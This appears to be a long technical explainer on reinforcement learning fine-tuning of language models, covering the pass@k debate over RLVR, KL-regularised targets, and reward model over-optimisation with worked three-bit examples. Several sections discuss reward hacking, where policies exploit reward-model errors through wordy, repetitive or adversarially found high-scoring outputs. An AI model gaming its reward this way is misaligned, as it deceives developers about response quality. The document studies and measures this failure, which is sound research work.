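A rare good choice learns slowly even after it starts to appear. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, calculate the average change in a token's score before the softmax. With the average reward as baseline, it is proportional to the token's probability times its advantage. Suppose a policy chooses among three tokens at one position:

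| Token | Probability | Pass rate afterwards | Advantage | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 49% | 0% | −0.41 | −0.201 |
| good | 50% | 80% | 0.39 | 0.195 |
| best | 1% | 100% | 0.59 | 0.006 |

At first, the good token is reinforced 33 times as strongly as the best one. Once the good token has nearly all the probability, the average pass rate approaches 80% and the good token's advantage approaches zero. The best token still has an advantage of about 0.2, so its probability rises whenever the policy samples it. Yao and colleagues call the first stage exploitation and the second exploration. The second stage can take a very long time to begin, and a finite batch may contain no examples of the best token.

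The reverse KL divergence also penalizes omissions only lightly, because it averages over the policy's samples. Suppose a policy keeps the target's proportions on some set of responses and never produces the rest. If the target gives that set a total probability of m, the divergence is ln(1/m). Omitting half of the target's probability therefore gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, which lowers the objective by 0.69β. At β = 0.05, that is about 0.035 reward points.

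A network of limited capacity may do better on this objective by covering only half of the target. Suppose that covering both halves would make it write bad responses 5% of the time, that these score one point less than the good ones, and that the reference model writes good and bad responses equally often. At β = 0.05, the bad responses would add about 0.80 to the reverse KL, while leaving out half of the target adds only ln 2, or about 0.69. The policy that writes only half of the good responses therefore does better.

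### How good the reference model has to be

Better exploration might find rare responses with fewer samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how large this reduction can be. Their learner can request samples from the language model and rewards for those samples, and they count the two kinds of request separately. They consider policies proportional to π_ref × exp(f/β), where f is a weighted sum of d features of the response.

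An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative responses can bring the objective within ε of its maximum with a number of rewards that grows only as d²/ε², regardless of the reference model's coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

The number of samples needed depends on coverage. For rewards that span one point, Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case it is at least on the order of the smallest of three quantities: the largest ratio π*/π_ref, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2). A learner can avoid this bound only by requesting rewards for at least about an eighth of all possible responses. The proof uses a problem in which the learner must find a single good response. The learner can draw from the reference model until that response appears, or search for feature weights that make it likely, which takes exponentially long when there are many features.

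Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It draws many responses from the reference model but requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already scored. It then fits a reward function and uses rejection sampling to explore. The number of samples grows in proportion to the coverage ratio, but the number of rewards doesn't depend on it. They also prove that algorithms that explore only with the policies they train can't request this few rewards and still run in polynomial time, so some of the computation has to happen while generating responses.

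Another algorithm can relax the coverage requirement by working one token at a time. It depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses, provided that next-token probabilities can represent the target and the target's values have a suitable linear form. In the 100-bit example, this lowers the coverage ratio from about 2^99 to below 2.

Real networks are not linear in a fixed set of features, but they may behave almost as if they were during fine-tuning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear approximation around the starting weights often closely reproduces models trained with automatic checkers, and that the models' internal features barely change during training.

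### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a checker provides the rewards, lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with pass rate p, the expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

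The average pass rate can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose training raises the pass rate on one problem from 50% to 95% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.6%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%, because the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 23%.

The target distribution would never produce such a decline. With a reward of 1 for passing, it turns a reference pass rate of p into

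p × e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p × e^(1/β))

which is higher than p whenever p lies between 0 and 1. Pass@k under the target is therefore at least as high as under the reference model, for every problem and every k. A fine-tuned model that falls below its base model at large k has missed the target on some problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by GRPO on mathematics. The trained models did better with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. They found the same pattern in programming and visual reasoning.

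Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23.

Another test was whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. For two competition problems, the base model gave these solutions about as much probability per token as its own likelier responses. Two problems are a small sample, but the base model also solved nearly all the competition problems that the trained model solved. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) tested.

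Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 during training helped only slightly. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. At that β, the target makes a passing response e^1000 times as likely as a failing one that was equally likely before training, so the penalty hardly changes the target. Yue and colleagues sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and the guarantee about pass@k applies only to unmodified sampling. But raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's didn't close the gap.

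### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

Critics replied that these runs had stopped too early. According to Yao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that prolonged training lets a model reach new regions of the solution space, and Wu and colleagues found occasional correct solutions that the base model could not reach. Nguyen and colleagues note that the gains from longer training appeared on synthetic reasoning tasks. The base model starts out much weaker on such tasks than on standard mathematics.

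*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a vision-language model solved no mazes that required at least five steps or two turns, even with 512 attempts. After training on mazes of up to five steps and two turns, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes and some longer mazes that it hadn't trained on. The paper concludes that the base model contained no valid solutions. That conclusion is too strong, because a pass rate of one in 10,000 would usually give no success in 512 attempts. Still, a user making any realistic number of attempts would not have gotten these solutions from the base model.

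*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for how a model can start solving long problems without gaining new skills. Solving a long problem requires getting every step right. If each of 20 steps succeeds independently 70% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 0.08% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. A model can get better at the steps by training on shorter problems, where it often succeeds, and then solve long problems that gave it no reward before.

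*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning finds few new solutions because supervised fine-tuning has already shown most models correct solutions to the same questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. This doesn't fully account for the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics runs also started from base models without supervised fine-tuning. In those runs, the base models often overtook the trained models only at k above 32, so a rise in pass@32 doesn't rule out the same pattern.

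### Gains hidden by losses

Overall pass@k can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems and tracked individual test problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

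Some of the apparent gains could be luck, since a problem with a pass rate of one in 500 has a 60% chance of no success in 256 attempts. Chen and colleagues analyse this sampling noise separately, and they also tested the idea by changing which problems they updated the model on. During training, the model generates eight responses per problem. When they updated it only on problems where all eight failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

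The proposed explanation is that pass@256 saturates quickly. If one of eight attempts passes and the true rate is near 1/8, then 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates the policy on the solutions it already produces most often. Even in the first epoch of ordinary training, most updates went to problems with at least one success. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on the two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

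A problem can still provide a training signal when every response to it fails. Each failed response becomes less likely, and the other tokens gain probability in proportion to their current probabilities, so the policy moves towards alternatives that were already likely. GRPO would provide no signal in this case, because every response in the group would have an advantage of zero.

Chen and colleagues used the finding to develop a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It estimates from the eight results how much a problem could still add to pass@k, and it skips problems that are nearly solved. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

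| Benchmark | Pass@1: base | Pass@1: gating | Pass@256: base | Pass@256: plain policy gradient | Pass@256: gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The method mostly prevents drops in performance. Its one large gain, on AIME 2025, is three problems out of 30. On OlympiadBench, GRPO's pass@1 of 39.6% was higher than the method's. All these results come from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

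Longer training lowered pass@256 here but reportedly raised it on synthetic tasks. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model already knows and can therefore forget. They pretrained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then fine-tuned it with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. When they fine-tuned it on the rare digits, pass@k rose at first, then fell as the network forgot the common ones. Pass@k did not fall this way in a randomly initialised network, which had nothing to forget. On this account, if a language model starts near zero on a task, it can only improve, whereas in mathematics it can forget more solutions than it learns.

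*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary training without outside help mainly reweights responses the base model can already write. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that training changes the output distribution but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. The target is also only a reweighting of the reference model, since it gives no probability to responses the reference model can't write. Reweighting can still make a solution practical for the first time by raising its probability from one in a million to one in ten. Losing solutions that the base model could find is a clearer departure from the target.

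### Measuring the distance when Z is unknown

Pass rates show that a policy has missed the target but not by how much. The reverse KL divergence from the target equals log Z(x) minus 1/β times the objective, and only log Z(x) is unknown.

This term cancels when developers compare two policies on the same prompts, so the difference between the policies' objectives, divided by β, is the difference between their distances from the target. In the three-bit example, the reference model scores 0.157 higher on the objective than the policy that always writes 111, so it is 0.157 closer to the target.

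Measuring the distance itself requires an estimate of Z(x). Korbak and colleagues estimate it by averaging importance weights over samples, and they use the same weights to estimate the forward KL during training. If the samples miss an important region, the policy appears closer to the target than it is. In the 100-bit example, this method almost certainly estimates Z as 1 instead of 2, so the untrained reference model would seem to match the target exactly, although the true distance is ln 2.

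Checking whether the penalised reward is the same for all responses does not require computing Z(x), but it also misses responses the policy never generates. Suppose a three-bit policy never generates 111 and generates each of the other seven strings with probability 1/7. Every response it generates has a penalised reward of −ln(8/7), so the variance is zero, as it would be at the target. But 111 has 9/16 of the target's probability, and the policy's reverse KL is 0.83.

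With a pass/fail checker, developers can calculate the target's pass rate from β and the reference model's pass rate, then compare it with the policy's. The KL divergence between two biased coins with these pass rates equals the policy's full KL divergence from the target along the idealised training path that Tan and Hong analyse. For any other policy it is only a lower bound, because it ignores differences within the passing and failing groups. Suppose 110 and 111 both have a reward of ln 9 and β = 1, so that the target writes each with probability 37.5%. A policy that writes 111 75% of the time, never writes 110 and otherwise matches the target has the correct pass rate, so the divergence between the coins is zero, but the policy's full divergence from the target is 0.52.

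Samples from the target can reveal parts of it that the policy omits. The average penalised reward over target samples minus the average over policy samples, all divided by β, equals the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. Z(x) cancels in the subtraction, and the result is large or infinite when the policy omits part of the target. For the reference model in the three-bit example, the result is 1.236 − 0.275, or 0.96, which is the sum of 0.54 and 0.42.

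Researchers have such samples mainly for small problems, like the 30-bit strings in the first tests of the distributional policy gradient. Rohatgi and colleagues measured the distance for their backtracking sampler on the three-letter example, and Korbak and colleagues estimated it for small GPT-2 models.

For the larger models in the pass@k dispute, Yue et al. and Chen et al. report pass rates, not distance from the target. They mostly set the KL penalty to zero in their own training runs, and without a penalty the objective doesn't define a single target to measure distance from.

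## Can the scores be trusted on every response that can be scored?

A reward model returns a number for any string of tokens, because the network's arithmetic works on any input, but whether that number means anything depends on the training data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, for example, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons of responses from a single language model with 4 billion parameters. Nearly all of those responses would have been readable attempts at an answer. Two networks could fit such comparisons equally well and still give very different rewards to a string of random tokens.

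Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal this, because they come from the same source as the training comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that a reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space where optimisation will search for high scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tests ten reward models more thoroughly, by using each to rank every possible one-token response to a prompt. Nobody can do this for answers of ordinary length, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible responses of just two tokens.

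### A perfect sampler with no reference model

Even when responses have a maximum length, gibberish outweighs good responses in the reward-only distribution unless the reward gap between them is enormous. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the logarithm of the number of strings, ln N, is about 1,082. If S of these strings are sensible and each scores g points higher than every meaningless string, the sensible strings have more total weight only if

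g > β × (ln N − ln S) = β × (1,082 − ln S), approximately.

If 1,000 different tokens were acceptable at every position, ln S would be 691, and g would have to exceed 391β. No dataset can establish a gap that large at β = 1. Even if sensible responses won all of a million comparisons against random strings, that would be good evidence for a gap of only about 13 points. The required gap grows in proportion to length, reaching 3,910β for responses of 1,000 tokens, while the network's rewards stay in the same range.

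The formula assumes that all meaningless strings score the same. On that assumption, lowering β helps, and any β below 0.051 meets the condition if sensible strings lead by 20 points. But when meaningless strings' scores vary, a small β gives most of their weight to the highest scorers among them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with two open reward models. One model's scores were roughly normally distributed, and the other's had a single peak and a slight skew towards high scores.

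Suppose the scores of all meaningless 100-token strings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest would be about 46 points above the average, well above the sensible strings' 20, and no value of β would let the sensible strings dominate. A perfect sampler would write random-looking text at large β and the strings that the reward model overrates most at small β. A sample of 30,000 strings reaches only about four standard deviations above the average, so it can't show where the scores stop following a normal distribution.

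The reward-only distribution can work when there are few possible responses and all of them make sense. Wang and colleagues ran tests on multiple-choice science questions where the only allowed responses were the letters A to E. When the reward was highly accurate, almost ignoring the reference model gave the best results.

### What the reference model adds

The reference model supplies the missing preference for sensible text, because the target distribution in effect adds β log π_ref(y | x) to each reward. Like the required gap, this term is proportional to β and tends to grow in magnitude with response length.

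Kwa and colleagues used a method designed for attacking language models to search for 133-token strings with high rewards. The highest-scoring string they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. An ordinary response of the same length, averaging −1.1 per token, would have a log probability of about −146. With Llama 2-chat as the reference model, the string's reward would therefore have to be about 1,190β higher than the ordinary response's for the two to be equally likely under the distribution the reward model defines.

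However, some bad responses are much more probable than random tokens. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of bad response once in a million samples. If the reward model overrates these responses by about 14β relative to ordinary ones, which is 0.7 points at β = 0.05, they make up about half of the target's output.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose the correct rewards in the three-bit example are still ln 9 for 111 and 0 for every other string, but the reward model wrongly gives 000 a reward of ln 81, about 4.4. Researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward and a more trusted judge's score the gold reward, which in this example is the correct reward.

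| Method | Probability of 000 | Probability of 111 | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| best-of-5 | 48.7% | 27.6% | 2.75 | 0.61 |
| best-of-16 | 88.2% | 10.8% | 4.11 | 0.24 |
| best-of-32 | 98.6% | 1.4% | 4.36 | 0.03 |
| exact target, β = 1 | 84.4% | 9.4% | 3.91 | 0.21 |

With a few draws, best-of-N returns 111 or 000 more often in place of ordinary strings, so the gold reward rises. With more draws, 000 usually appears among them and outscores 111. The exact target is worse than the untrained reference model, even though the reward model is wrong about only one string.

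*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) calls such a measurable decline in a stronger judge's scores "reward over-optimisation". "Reward hacking" is the broader term for behaviour that earns proxy reward in a way the developers would not endorse. Typical examples are repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers.

Random errors alone need not cause a decline in gold reward. Suppose a response's proxy reward is its gold reward plus an independent error, and the gold reward and error are normally distributed with the same variance. A response whose proxy reward is four points above average then has an expected gold reward only two points above average. Selecting responses with high proxy rewards tends to pick overrated ones, but expected gold reward still rises with proxy reward.

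Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) conclude in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the declines they observed must have another cause, mainly that the responses were unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

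### Measuring over-optimisation

Human judgements were too expensive for a detailed measurement, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimised language models against these proxies with best-of-N, for N up to 60,000, and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

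The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of KL(π || π_ref), these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. According to this formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at d = a/b. The KL divergence at the peak is therefore a quarter of the KL divergence at which the gain disappears. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation.

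Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimise. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy reward instead, the gold rewards were similar, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

Adding a KL penalty didn't increase the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, which had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

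Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found the same rise and fall with smaller open models. After one round of reward modelling and PPO, the average gold reward became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200.

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose one. They model gold rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a policy may use a KL divergence of at most K, and the dataset has M comparisons, the average gain in gold reward is at most

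σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of n normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. With p = 1, increasing the data from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises this limit by only 39%.

The formula also suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM), which is about 6 for M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001. This is a rough guide at best, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

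Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They measured the peak gold reward for datasets of M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. The first two are too close to tell apart on that model, but tests on the larger proxies favoured √(ln M). They found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-N with weights proportional to exp(r/β) on 8,192 samples per prompt, which approximates the target distribution.

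The proof uses an ideal proxy, whose score for each response is the average gold reward given all the comparisons. With such a proxy, a policy's expected gold reward always equals its expected proxy reward, so optimisation may stop helping but does no harm on average. Ordinary training doesn't produce this proxy, so the theory explains why limited data restrict the gain, but not why the gold reward falls.

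### When a small KL divergence is no protection

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a KL penalty can limit the damage from reward errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Their answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) for every positive c. Suppose the reference model's responses have a reward above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Responses with rewards above 1,000 then have a total probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to 1% increases the average reward by about 15 points, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15.

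Further into the tail, the same gain requires less KL divergence. Giving responses above one million a total probability of 1 in 100,000 also gains 15 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the distribution were light-tailed, with a probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, both changes would gain about 10 points and each would require a KL divergence of about 10.

If the extreme rewards come from errors, the responses that receive them can be mediocre. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a KL divergence from the reference model close to zero, and no more true utility than that model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Heavy-tailed rewards also make Z(x) infinite at every β, so the target distribution does not exist and cannot be sampled.

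The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. It also assumes that rewards are unbounded. If response length is capped, there are finitely many responses, so rewards have a maximum and their distribution can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues reply that a distribution can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

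The reward models tested mostly appeared light-tailed. An adversarial search found a high-reward string, but a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama 2-chat. These results are reassuring about strings that look like random tokens, but neither the samples nor the search could cover all the responses a policy might find.

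Light tails aren't sufficient for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the target's average true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is essential, as they show with a counterexample in which X depends on V. There, V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error X has mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise.

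The errors are unbiased at every level of utility, but very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses, because only those can be greatly overrated. Kwa and colleagues state that the average utility of responses selected for ever higher scores approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because within the mediocre range, higher utility still makes a high score more likely. Either way, stronger selection can't raise the average utility beyond the mediocre range.

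They suggest that such dependence explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Rare errors can also dominate the distribution without heavy tails. An overestimate of 14β is enough for responses that the reference model produces once in a million samples.

### Correcting the reward

Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses focuses human judgements on the errors that optimisation has exposed. In the three-bit example, 84% of samples from the faulty target are 000, so most new comparisons would include it. Judges would soon show that it is no better than the other ordinary strings.

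Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d across k rounds of retraining would add b × d × ln k to the gold reward. The second round would add 0.69bd, the third 0.41bd and the fourth 0.29bd. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In each, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the responses, and PPO optimised a policy against the new reward model.

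When each policy started again from the original model, the gold reward stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high KL divergence. Some over-optimisation remained. Most methods improved little after the third round, which fits the predicted pattern. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected worked better than training it on only the newest ones.

Starting from the previous round's policy was risky. Once that policy had over-optimised, further training with a better reward model often failed to repair it, and the average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

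Another approach is to combine several reward models. Suppose one of three models makes the error on 000 and the other two are correct. Their average reward for 000 is (ln 81)/3, which reduces the target probability of 000 from 84% to 22%. Using the lowest of the three scores removes the error. If all three models make the same mistake, neither method helps.

Reward models often share mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ensembles whose members started from different pretraining runs withstand optimisation better than those that differ only in fine-tuning, but their members still share some errors. It also cites a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their error, partly because the models came from the same language model. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), averaging has a further weakness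 because a policy can find responses that only some members of the ensemble overrate.

Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. When the models had 70 million parameters each, averaging their scores gave no significant improvement over using the latest model alone. When they had 160 million each, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest one came close to the results of training one model on all the data.

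Wang and colleagues calculate how much shared errors matter in a simple case. Each model scores the right answer 1 point higher than the wrong one on average, and the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. One model then chooses correctly 69% of the time. Averaging the scores of ten models raises this to 94% if their errors are independent, but only to 75% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more models cannot raise accuracy above 76%.

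Their remedy is to measure how much weight to give each model. The simplest version samples from a distribution proportional to π_ref(y | x)^α × exp(w × r(x, y)), where w replaces 1/β. An α above 1 favours responses that the reference model already finds likely. The program chooses α and w to maximise the gold reward on a small calibration set. In the faulty three-bit example, α has no effect because the reference model is uniform. Setting w to its best value, about 0.41, raises the average gold reward from 0.21 to 0.37.

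The experiment on multiple-choice science questions combined an image-and-text model with an artificial reward of adjustable accuracy. The model alone answered 63.4% correctly when sampling and 66.1% when it always took its most likely answer. Choosing answers by the reward alone gave exactly the reward's accuracy, however low. The calibrated combination generally did better than either alone. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, the best weight on the reward, w, was negative, because a high reward then indicated that an answer was probably wrong.

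In a second test, four small language models scored solutions to school mathematics problems by the probability they assigned to each solution. One model generated the candidate solutions, and the program calibrated the weights of all four on 200 problems. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over runs with 20 to 200 candidates.

| Model that wrote the candidates | Single sample | Best-of-N with the best single score or sum | Calibrated sampling | Highest calibrated score |
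|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Best-of-N achieved nearly as much, so most of the gain came from choosing among many candidates. Calibration also requires some prompts with known answers or trusted ratings. The calibrated weights may no longer work well if later prompts expose different errors.

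### Separating a bad target from bad sampling

Korbak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can fail either because the target doesn't express what people want or because the policy doesn't match the target. A better sampler fixes only the second problem and can make the first worse.

Soft best-of-N picks one of N draws with probability proportional to exp(r/β). In the faulty three-bit example, with β = 1 and two draws, its average gold reward is 0.41. As N grows, the distribution of its samples converges to the target, and the average falls to 0.21. Judged only by gold reward, the sampler would seem to get worse as it became more accurate.

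Developers therefore need to track the RLHF objective and the quality of the responses separately. If a new training method raises the objective but independent judges like the responses less, the reward, β or the reference model needs to change. If another method achieves a higher objective on the same prompts, the original policy has not reached the target distribution, regardless of how the judges rate its responses.

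Developers can also examine individual mistakes, where the policy wrote a bad response y1 when a good response y2 was possible. They can compute the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities from only the two rewards and the reference model's probabilities. In the faulty example, the target makes 000 nine times as likely as 111, so a policy that writes 000 more often is following its target. If the target made y2 more likely but the policy rarely wrote it, training would be at fault. Real prompts have many good and bad responses, so developers should compare several of each, because a single pair can mislead.

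A correct reward can also produce a narrow target, so a narrow range of answers is not by itself evidence of a faulty reward. Developers need new judgements of the policy's own responses to find reward errors, and those judgements are noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which human raters agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. A gold reward model avoids this noise in experiments, but Gao and colleagues point out that it leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want.
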